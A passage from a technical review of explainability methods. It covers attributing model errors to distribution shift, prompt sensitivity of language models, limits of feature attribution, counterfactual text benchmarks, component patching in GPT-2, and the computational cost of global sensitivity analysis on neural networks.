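This method averages the effect of changing the experts first and the effect of changing them second. Nobody has data in which only one part changed, so Gordaliza and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the old data from the new. They used the classifiers' estimated odds, which show how much more common each case is in the new data, as weights to estimate the missing combinations.

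They used scans of 53 patients from four centres, which seven experts had annotated. In the first test, they trained the model on one expert's annotations and compared its output with another's. In the second, they trained it on three centres and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the average contributions to the drop in two measures of overlap between the model's lesions and the expert's, with the spread after the ± sign:

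| Test | Measure | Due to experts (%) | Due to scanners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New expert | Dice | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| New expert | F1 | 12.8 ± 14.8 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre | Dice | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |
| New centre | F1 | 8.4 ± 9.8 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

The part that the researchers meant to change received the larger share in both tests, which is some evidence that the method works. But the spreads are mostly larger than the averages, so the attribution for any single pair of experts could be quite different from the average. The other part should have received almost nothing, but it received between 1.6% and 8.4%. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that this happened in the first test because different experts annotated different sets of patients. They recommend testing the method on synthetic data with known right answers. A drop due to the experts may also have little to do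 with the model's quality, since the new expert might have a different idea of where a lesion ends.

The method also needs a correct account of how the data arise. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when this account is wrong. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people really listen less, or because a database fault fills in zeros. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, in both situations. One method reweights old customers, which assumes that the population changed. The other matches new records to old customers and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only the records changed. These were the average errors:

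| What really changed | Assuming the score stayed the same | Assuming the population changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was correct, but when the assumption was wrong, the method did worse than assuming no change. If many applicants' incomes suddenly dropped to zero, a bank would likewise not know whether people had lost their jobs or a data feed had broken. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline for faults and, when one occurs, reproducing it in older data with known outcomes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) similarly describes tracing an alert back through the system to find out whether a software fault or a change in the outside world caused it.

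Banks often have to wait months to learn whether borrowers default, but they can explain a change in a model's average prediction right away. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) attributes such changes to changes in the shares of people in different subgroups. In an invented example, a model approves 20% of unemployed applicants, 50% of employed applicants with low incomes and 90% of other employed applicants. In a recession, the share of applicants with jobs falls from 90% to 80%, and among those with jobs, the share with low incomes rises from 40% to 50%. The approval rate drops from 68.6% to 60%. Using Shapley values, the method attributes 5.2 percentage points of this drop to job losses and 3.4 to lower incomes among employed applicants.

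For models more complex than a single decision tree, the method adds a term for any change the subgroups don't explain. In one example, a random forest classified breast tumours as malignant or not, and its predicted malignancy rate fell by 25.3 percentage points between two periods. The best tree explained all but 0.4% of this fall and attributed most of it to a single feature of the cells.

In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) proposes a procedure for diagnosing why a credit model has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The bank first checks whether the decline could be due to chance, then adjusts for changes in the mix of loan products, and then for changes in the applicants' features. It treats any remaining decline as possible deterioration of the model itself. This order is practical because the causes that are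 easiest to rule out come first, but effects that belong partly to later steps can be attributed to earlier ones. Wang tested the procedure only in simulations.

### Rewording prompts

Language models have no list of inputs with natural ranges, so researchers often vary the wording of a prompt instead. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how small format changes affect the way 50 open models combine the words of a question. They used five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. For each template, they masked different combinations of words and recorded the log odds of the correct answer. They used these values to calculate the interactions among words, which are Borgonovo's finite-change indices with a fully masked question as the starting point.

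When two templates led to different answers, about half of the strong interactions reversed direction, and fewer than 7% kept both their direction and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions were unstable. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06 when the template changed. An explanation of a model's answer to one version of a prompt may therefore not apply to another version, even if the answer is identical.

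Qin and colleagues measured the average relative change on a scale from 0 to 2 and found scores from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For two effects in the same direction, even a score of 1.27 means one is about four and a half times as large as the other. However, the measure gives the maximum score to any change of direction, including a change from a moderate positive effect to a negligible negative one. The scores also depend on how the models respond to questions with masked words, which few users would send.

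Four factors made the interactions more stable: fine-tuning on instructions, larger model size, worked examples in the prompt, and using all of the model's parameters for every word instead of routing words to specialised parts. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words and hardly improved interactions among many words, which were the least stable.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied answer quality instead. They had one language model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, twice with each of five strategies: paraphrasing, adding irrelevant background, changing the style, making the wording vaguer and adding typing errors. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100.

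Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between versions. The fitted line was

average score = 93.6 − 1.083 · standard deviation,

and it accounted for 70% of the variance in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that quality and robustness have common causes in the wording. Part of the relationship may come from the scale itself, because an instruction whose answers average 95 out of 100 has little room for variation. The results also come from a single answering model and a single AI judge.

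A more direct test was to rewrite the instructions with technical terms and explicit directions. For programming tasks, this reduced the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised their average from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the scores also became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 9.1 to 4.3, but their average fell from 79 to 73.

Some of the rewrites in this experiment may have changed the task. The vaguer versions included phrases such as "if applicable", but the judge compared every answer with the original instruction, so a model could lose points for responding sensibly to the vaguer request.

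Even perfect rewording tests only shifts that keep the meaning, so any change in the model's answer is a fault. Removing "NOT" from the question about eggs changes the right answer, and a good model should respond to it. Some benchmarks test this ability with texts that people have edited to change the correct label. A bank's chatbot would also need it in a recession, because customers' questions would change in meaning as well as wording. For example, more of them would ask what happens if they miss a payment.

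## Whether attributions predict behaviour at changed inputs

Attribution scores only compare one input with a baseline, but people often use them to predict how the model will respond to changes. A refused applicant whose income has a large negative score will expect a raise to help, and a risk manager may expect an input with a score of zero to stay unimportant in a recession. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to find out how much people can learn from such explanations about the model's output at other inputs.

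### Opposite behaviour, identical scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat predicting a model's behaviour from attributions as a statistical test. A user sees the attribution scores for one input and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small increase in x1 raises the output, or that it lowers it. The user may apply any rule to the scores, including a randomized one. Two probabilities measure the rule's quality: how often it answers "raises" when that is true, and how often it answers "lowers" when that is true. Each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

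Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability p will be right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve a higher sum if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline average, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores.

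The running function, f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, shows how this can happen. Here are the SHAP scores at (0, 0, 0) for f and two variants, with all three inputs uniform on [−1, 1] as the baseline:

| Function | SHAP scores | Effect of raising x1 by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 3·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 0) | +0.5 |
| 3·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| −x1 + 3·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 |

The scores are all zero because each term equals its own average at this point. A user cannot tell from them whether raising x1 would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

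The point (0, 0, 0) is convenient, but the same thing can happen elsewhere. At any point with x1 = 0.5, the SHAP score of x1 in the running function is 0.5. Now replace the term x1 with h(x1), a bent line through these points:

| x1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x1) | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Like the original term, h averages zero over the range and equals 0.5 at x1 = 0.5, so all the scores stay the same. But raising x1 slightly now lowers the output.

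The proof works similarly. For a term that involves only one input, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give that input the term's current value minus its average over the baseline. One can therefore construct two models with opposite slopes near the input's current value and bend them elsewhere until their current values and baseline averages match. The user sees the same scores for both, so any rule based on those scores that answers "raises" with probability p for one model does so for the other.

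This construction requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, since otherwise bending the function outside it would not change the average. The class of possible models must also include such bent functions. Neural networks meet this condition because a few ReLU units can produce h.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to several practical tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, detecting whether it relies on a spurious feature, and finding *recourse*, a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. The result concerns a fixed model with exact scores, whereas in the theorem of Caraker and colleagues, rankings conflict because retraining produces different models.

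### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, so a user who knows more about the model can learn more from the scores. If a model is linear, dividing an input's score by the input's distance from the baseline average gives the slope. For x1 = 0.5 in the running function, this gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, the correct slope. The calculation fails for h because h is not linear. A bank that uses a linear scorecard can therefore draw conclusions from SHAP scores that would be unsafe for a neural network.

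*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) develops a related idea for many kinds of explanation, calling an explanation informative if it rules out functions that the prediction alone does not. Faithful explanations can fail this test. For example, the zero gradient of a piecewise constant function correctly describes the flat stretch around an input, but doesn't show where the next jump is or how large it will be.

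The theorem does not apply to gradients when the input change is tiny. At (0, 0, 0), the gradients of the three functions in the first table are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so they distinguish all three. They also show that h is decreasing at x1 = 0.5. For large changes, however, gradients can be as misleading as SHAP. The slope of h at 0.5 is −1, which predicts that lowering x1 to −1 will raise the output by 1.5, but doing so lowers the output by 1.5.

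Because a worst case does not show how often such failures occur in trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as one about contrived functions, although a method's success in such tests still depends on which question the user asks and how large a change it involves.

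### Running the model instead

A user who can state a question precisely may not need an attribution. As with forward marginal effects, two model runs are enough to find out whether raising x1 by 0.5 raises the output at one point. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods.

Answering questions about a whole region takes more runs. Suppose a lender approves outputs above 3.5, and an applicant at (0, 0, 0) asks whether any combination of changes within the ranges would lead to approval. For the running function, only about one random point in 1,650 gives an output above 3.5. A search of 5,000 random points has a 95% chance of finding at least one, but finding none would not prove that none exists. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs such a search needs to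 reach a chosen error rate, and in one of their examples the number is roughly 20,000.

Running the model on changed inputs is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know which changes to try. An attribution may suggest some, which the analyst can then test directly.

### An explanation that fits until the inputs shift

An explanation can match a model closely on familiar inputs and still fail when the mix of inputs changes. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this by treating an explanation as a simplified model that makes its own predictions. The theorem has three assumptions:

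- The loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, lies between 0 and some limit B.
- On the training distribution P, the average losses of the explanation and the true model differ by at most a small amount ε.
- In some region A of the data, the explanation's average loss is higher than the true model's by at least δ.

Li then moves a share λ of the probability to that region:

new distribution = (1 − λ)·P + λ·(P restricted to A).

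On this new distribution, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least

λ·δ − ε.

The proof is that the part of the new distribution that still follows P contributes at least −(1 − λ)·ε to the difference, and the part from region A contributes at least λ·δ.

Suppose we use x1 alone as a simplified explanation of the running function, and x3 lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in 999 of every 1,000 cases and is either −1 or 1 in the remaining one. The explanation's mean squared error is only 0.013, and x1 accounts for 96% of the variance in the output, but in the rare cases the mean squared error is 3. Moving a tenth of the probability to those cases raises the overall error to 0.31 and lowers x1's share of the variance to 52%. The theorem's lower bound on this error is 0.1 · 3 − 0.013 = 0.287.

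This shift moves only 10% of the probability, but it makes the rare cases about a hundred times as common. A recession could cause a similar increase in a kind of applicant that the bank had seldom seen. The theorem does not show that this will happen, because it constructs a shift towards the region where the explanation is weakest. A shift towards cases where the explanation works well would do no harm.

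Li argues that every explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. This does not quite establish the third assumption, because the errors might be too small or too rare to matter. Li also describes the true model as robust to the shift, but the theorem shows only that its loss changes by at most λ·B. This bound is never smaller than λ·δ, so the true model might also become considerably worse.

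The paper's other example is a credit score with a known linear formula based on length of history, inquiries, delinquencies and credit utilisation. Li trained five accurate models on 10,000 simulated cases and calculated SHAP scores for each. The true average scores were 24 for delinquencies and 25 for utilisation, and two of the five models reversed their order. Accurate models again gave conflicting rankings, although a one-point difference would rarely affect a decision.

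Li's remedy is to generate a set of good explanations and combine them. This may average out some individual errors. But the combined explanation is itself a single explanation, so the theorem also applies to it if it is systematically wrong in some region.

### Interactions compared with correlation

Interactions and correlated inputs can both make explanations inaccurate. At Sandia National Laboratories, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compared their effects using two functions simple enough to have known answers:

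y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 + x4,

y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3·x4.

The inputs followed normal distributions centred on zero, with the spread increasing from x1 to x4. In the second function, x3 and x4 matter only through their product, as x2 and x3 do in the running function. Smith and colleagues tested both functions with independent inputs and with x1 and x2 perfectly correlated. In each of the four cases, they drew 1,000 points, trained a random forest on them and calculated each input's importance by several methods. They also derived exact Shapley values from the formulas as a reference.

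With all the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the fidelity for input j was

1 − |reference score − estimated score|.

The explanations matched the reference best when the inputs were independent and did not interact, although LIME and SHAP still underestimated x2. Correlation alone reduced fidelity for every method, most of all for the Sobol estimates, whose standard formulas assume independence. Adding the interaction reduced fidelity more than adding correlation did. A version of SHAP designed for correlated inputs did worse than ordinary SHAP when there was an interaction. The importance scores built into random forests did best overall, including when the inputs were correlated and also interacted.

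This ranking of the two problems depends on how strong the interaction is, so it may not hold for other models. The paper gives the inputs' distributions as N(0, 1) to N(0, 4) without specifying whether the second number is a variance or a standard deviation. With independent inputs, the product x3·x4 accounts for 35% of the variance in y if it is a variance and 78% if it is a standard deviation, so the interaction is large either way. The random forest may also have learned the product poorly from 1,000 points, and the fidelity measure would count that as an error in the explanation.

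Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP. Both methods explain single outputs, but the researchers pooled the methods' scores over the training set to answer a global question. For the running function, averaging the absolute SHAP scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while the Shapley effects are (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). Even exact SHAP scores would therefore have a fidelity of only 0.85 for x1 measured against Shapley effects. The study is better evidence against using pooled local scores as a global ranking than against using SHAP to explain one case.

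### Reviews rewritten by people

The Sandia study tested whether explanations identify the important inputs. A more direct test of whether they predict behaviour is to change an input and compare the resulting change in output with the predicted one. With text, it is difficult to change one thing realistically while leaving the rest alone.

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed. A review that praised the lobster might now complain about it, or not mention the food. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people labelled the aspects in each text, and by majority label, 99% of the edits had the intended effect. Five people also rated each text from one to five stars.

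Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict the star ratings. For BERT, an early language model, the average effects of changing an aspect from negative to positive were close to the human ones for food and noise, but too large for the other two:

| Aspect | Change in human ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
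| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An explanation method is meant to describe the model, so it should reproduce the right-hand column. For each pair of texts, Abraham and colleagues compared the change a method predicted in the model's output with the actual change, in both direction and size.

Most methods did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline predicts the effect of better service by finding another real review that has good service and the same labels for everything else. It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the other one. One method, which removes information about a concept from the model's internal state, matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the change in output.

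The baseline was given the change to predict and could use estimated labels for all four aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, two of the methods it beat, used neither. TCAV is a gradient method that measures how the output responds to a small movement of the internal state towards a concept, and ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts with Shapley values. They did poorly partly because such scores were not designed for this task, though people use them for it when they treat an attribution as a forecast. The baseline succeeded by running the model on a real text that resembled the changed one, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

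### Changes that affect other inputs

CEBaB changes one aspect and keeps everything else fixed, but in a realistic shift, one change often leads to others. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes these further changes. It uses explicit causal models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the model for personal statements, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, which affect how qualified the applicant is.

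A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text that fits these values, using a random persona and a template based on real writing. To create the changed version, the program alters one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. GPT-4o always picks its most probable next word, so random word choice adds no further differences between the two texts.

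Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test explanations of five models. One measure was the average distance between predicted and actual effects, where zero is perfect. The other, *order-faithfulness*, was how often an explanation correctly predicted which of two changes would have the larger effect on the score of a given class. Guessing would be right about half the time. These are the averages for local explanations:

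| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match with similar texts, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.44 to 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match with similar texts, using general-purpose models | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Ask a language model to write the changed text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the internal state (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

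The best method, again a form of matching, still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It was much better at explaining a small model trained on the task (an error of 0.16) than at explaining GPT-4o (0.48). Texts that a model trained on the task treats as similar may be less similar for GPT-4o, which had no such training.

Having a language model write the changed text worked better than matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it ranked the effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, whereas LIBERTy requires them to reproduce all the consequences of a change. Matching may also have an advantage on LIBERTy because the candidate texts come from the same causal model as the correct answers. The two benchmarks define a change differently, so an explanation could be accurate for one and not the other.

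Global explanations had similar problems. Toker and colleagues examined three examples in detail, and every method missed at least one of the three most important concepts in at least one of them. For GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, the most important concepts were work experience, education and race. The best method listed age instead of race, a serious mistake for anyone checking the system for discrimination.

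LIBERTy's causal models are deliberately simplified, and its texts are synthetic. This makes the correct answers exact within the benchmark, but the results may not carry over to texts by real patients or job applicants.

### Swapping or deleting a component

The same problem arises when researchers change the output of one component inside a language model instead of changing the prompt. Guo, Du and Chen showed in *Beyond Importance* (June 2026) that a component's importance can depend heavily on what replaces its output. They studied the 24 components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with twelve layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

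For each prompt, Guo and colleagues measured Y, the difference between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one. They then changed a component's output at the last position of the prompt in one of two ways. A deletion set it to zero. A swap used activation patching to copy in the component's output for another prompt, chosen from the ten most similar in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. For each type of change they calculated

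E[(Y − Y after the change)²] / [2·Var(Y)],

which has the same form as Jansen's estimate of the total Sobol index.

When the model had to recall facts, the methods disagreed sharply about the MLP in the first layer:

| Method | Rank among 24 components |
|---|---|
| AtP*, a gradient-based score | 13 |
| Direct contribution to the answer's score | 11 |
| Deletion | 9 |
| Swap | 1 |

In one example, GPT-2 correctly completed a sentence about the owner of Yahoo! Tech with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a sentence about the location of the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

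These rankings need not contradict one another, because the methods measure different effects. A gradient measures how the answer responds to a very small change in the component. Deletion measures how much worse the model does without the component's output, and a swap measures how much worse it does with the wrong output in its place. For x2 at (1, 1, 1) in the running function, a deletion lowers the output by 3 and a swap with −1 lowers it by 6, but a swap with another case that has x2 = 1 changes nothing.

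Part of the difference between deletions and swaps is arithmetic. Suppose a component's contribution to Y has mean m and variance v, and the rest of the model does not respond to it. A deletion then produces an average squared change in Y of v + m², while a swap with a random prompt produces 2v. Swaps are therefore more disruptive when the contribution varies a lot between prompts compared with its average size. For the first MLP, the index for swaps was 2.31 times the index for deletions, slightly above the ratio of 2 expected when m is zero. The formula is only a rough guide, because the prompts in the study were not random and later layers do respond to the first MLP.

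Guo and colleagues also investigated what information the MLP carries. The index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both the subject and the kind of fact requested. It was 0.172 when they shared a subject, but only 0.081 when they shared the kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship. The MLP therefore seems to carry mainly information about the kind of fact rather than the subject.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking could predict the effect of a much larger change. They kept the two components that ranked highest for swaps and deleted the other 22. The model still gave the correct answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two from the deletion ranking. The deletion ranking did worse even though the test itself used deletions. That ranking came from deleting components one at a time, which misses their interactions.

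The results depend on the task and the model. When GPT-2 had to decide which of two names completes a sentence, deleting the first MLP was more disruptive than swapping its output, and a late attention component was among the most important by both swaps and the gradient-based score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important component for recalling facts was the first attention component rather than the first MLP. Swaps can also create combinations of internal values that never occur in normal use. Guo and colleagues excluded components with an index above 1, which a true Sobol index cannot exceed, but a lower index does not guarantee that a combination is realistic.

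### Predicting how a model will generalise

Some researchers now judge an explanation mainly by how well it predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, warns that explanations checked only on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It proposes testing them on inputs changed in a controlled way, so that the mechanism the explanation describes still applies but shortcuts that could produce the same outputs no longer work. For example, if an explanation attributes a model's loan refusals to low income, one could test it on low-income applicants whose postcodes don't reveal their income.

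In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on hundreds of small language models. They trained the models on artificial tasks in which several rules fit the training distribution perfectly but gave different answers elsewhere. Accuracy on familiar data therefore could not show which rule a model had learned, but the models' attention patterns on that data predicted which rule they would follow on unfamiliar data.

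Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then disabled the internal patterns to see whether they caused the behaviour. In some cases, the patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. So a pattern can help predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't cause it. But this kind of prediction requires many comparable models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known, which a bank with a single loan model would not have.

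*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead identifies the internal mechanism that causes a language model to solve a task correctly on familiar inputs. For a new input, it checks whether the model is using the same mechanism, and predicts a correct answer if so. The paper tests this method on five tasks, each with several kinds of shift. The method predicts only whether an answer will be correct, not how the output will change. It also needs the model's internal values on the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer when the input arrives but cannot forecast the answer in advance.

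## What global methods cost on neural networks

Running a model on changed inputs gives more dependable answers than inferring them from an attribution, but a global analysis needs many runs. A simulator with a dozen inputs may need a few thousand. For most global methods, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and a neural network can have more than a hundred thousand inputs.

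### Counting the runs

The table below compares three models. The loan model takes 20 features, the image classifier takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers), and the language model takes a prompt of 1,000 *tokens*, which are words or word fragments. For d inputs, Sobol indices take N(d + 2) model runs and Morris walks take R(d + 1). The table uses N = 1,000 and R = 20. Averaging gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per sample point, however many inputs there are.

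| Model | Inputs | Sobol indices | Morris walks | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 20 | 22,000 runs | 420 runs | 1,000 passes each way |
| Image classifier | 150,528 | 150.5 million runs | 3 million runs | 1,000 passes each way |
| Language model | 1,000 | 1 million runs | 20,000 runs | 1,000 passes each way, for continuous inputs only |

The last entry is qualified because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and one can take derivatives with respect to those numbers. But the derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes to the numbers, not of replacing one word with another.

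Computing time hardly matters for the loan model, so the bank can use far more than 1,000 sample points, and it may need to. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated Sobol indices for a network with eight inputs and ten hidden units that predicts diabetes. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 and concluded that even a small network needs many points before the confidence intervals for its inputs' indices stop overlapping. By the formula above, the largest sample takes at least 655,360 runs. The result was usable, since a network retrained on only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin was right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs and 69% for the other four.

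Miao and Matveev are too pessimistic about computing time when they call the same method practically impossible for the larger networks used in computer vision. Fel and colleagues reported times that work out to about 620 runs per second for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a Tesla P100 graphics processor. At that speed, the 150.5 million runs in the table would take 68 hours and the Morris walks 81 minutes. A thousand gradients, at 0.031 seconds each, would take half a minute.

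The 68 hours would still not produce useful estimates of most first-order indices. The first-order indices of all the pixel values add up to at most 1, so they average less than 0.000007. With N = 1,000, Jansen's formula for the first-order index has a standard error of about 0.04, thousands of times larger than that average. The formula for the total index is more precise because it averages squared differences that shrink along with the index.

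The index of a single pixel would also mean little for ordinary photographs. In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) point out that a pixel keeps some of its meaning from one image to the next only if the images are aligned, as in collections of centred handwritten digits.

Images of digits are also small enough to analyse pixel by pixel. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, applied six global methods to a network that classifies 784-pixel digits with 99% accuracy. They used 50 Morris walks and a sample size of 300 for the Sobol indices, which by the formulas above require about 39,000 and 236,000 runs. They then tested how well the digits could be classified using only the pixels each method ranked highest. Morris walks did best with the top 84 pixels, despite needing about a sixth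 as many runs as the Sobol indices. Total Sobol indices also did well, while the average squared derivative gave inconsistent results. One network and one dataset are limited evidence, however.

For the language model, the million runs needed for the Sobol indices would use about a billion input tokens with a 1,000-token prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, listed a price of $8 per million input tokens in November 2026. At that price, the Sobol indices would cost about $8,000 and the Morris walks $160. Anthropic has offered a discount on large batches of requests that can wait, which would halve both figures. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices, the same billion tokens would cost $100 with GPT-6 Luna and $10,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

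These figures assume that the model answers in a word or two. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the extra output would add $20,000 at $40 per million tokens. The analyst also needs a number from every run. If a service returns only text, the analyst may not be able to tell how close the model came to a different answer, and can then analyse only which answer it gave.

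Using a smaller N reduces all these run counts. Jansen's formula can rank inputs well with 20 runs per input or fewer, at least on test functions with up to 100 inputs. With N = 20, the image classifier would need about 3 million runs, the same as for the Morris walks, but the indices themselves would be less precise. The other ways to save runs all rely on some assumption about the model or its inputs.

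### Grouping inputs

An analyst can group inputs and redraw each group as a single input. With g groups, the Sobol procedure takes N(g + 2) runs. If the 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences, grouping its tokens by sentence cuts the number of runs from a million to 52,000 and the price with Claude Fable 5.2 from $8,000 to about $420.

Grouping inputs hides which member of a group matters. In the running function, f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, the group of x2 and x3 has a total index of 0.75, but the analyst can't tell whether one or both of them produce it. Individually, x2 and x3 have first-order indices of 0, but the group's is 0.75 because their interaction counts as the group's own effect. If the analyst groups x1 with x2 instead, the group's first-order index is 0.25 and its total index is 1, because x2 interacts with x3, which is outside the group.

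As with single inputs, a group with a total index of zero is safe to discard, so an analyst could start with large groups and split only the important ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods for language models that work this way, scoring paragraphs first and then the sentences or words within them. This reduces computation only if importance is concentrated in a few places, because if every paragraph matters a little, the analyst has to split them all.

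The best-known use of grouping on image classifiers is the 2021 study by Fel and colleagues, who darkened regions of a photograph by random amounts. They divided each image into an 11 by 11 grid, which reduced 150,528 inputs to 121. With N = 32, they used 32 · 123 = 3,936 runs per image. This took 6.4 seconds with ResNet-50, about 200 times as long as a gradient map, which took 0.03 seconds. The method was still twice as fast as RISE, a leading method of the time that also needed only the model's outputs and used 8,000 runs.

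To find out what the extra time was worth, Fel and colleagues used a *deletion test*. They replaced pixels with grey, starting with those that an explanation scored highest, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A lower result means that the explanation found pixels the classifier relied on. These are the averages for 2,000 photographs:

| Network | Random order | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients | Total Sobol indices |
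|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.235 | 0.174 | 0.123 | 0.121 |
| VGG16 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
| EfficientNet | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.107 |

The Sobol indices beat the gradient map on all four networks, though only barely on EfficientNet. Integrated Gradients beat the Sobol indices on three of the four. So the Sobol method's main advantage was that it didn't need access to the network's internals. It also worked with fewer runs. With 492 runs, its score on ResNet50V2 worsened from 0.121 to 0.151 but was still better than the gradient map's.

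On text, the size of the change mattered more than the method. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on film reviews, deleting words instead of pixels. For BERT, simple occlusion, which removes one word at a time, scored 0.531, and the Sobol indices scored 0.662. The Sobol method's random masks removed about half of the words in a review, often including those that expressed the reviewer's verdict. When the masks removed only about 5% of the words, the method scored 0.527.

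Each of these indices explains a single image or review, so a different photograph needs another 3,936 runs. Explaining 1,000 photographs would take 3.9 million runs, more than the Morris walks in the first table require, and someone would still have to combine the 1,000 local explanations.

### Surrogates and existing data

A *surrogate* is a faster model that imitates the original. The analyst runs the original at a limited number of points, fits the surrogate to the results, and calculates the Sobol indices from the surrogate with almost no computation. The study of the CovidSim epidemic simulator used a polynomial as its surrogate. Palar and colleagues warn that surrogates add another layer of uncertainty and assumptions between the inputs and the response the analyst wants to understand.

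A linear surrogate for the running function can mislead an analyst. The best linear fit over the whole input distribution is x1 alone, so the surrogate gives x1 a total index of 1 and the other two inputs 0. The analyst can detect the problem by testing the surrogate on new points, where it explains only 25% of the variance.

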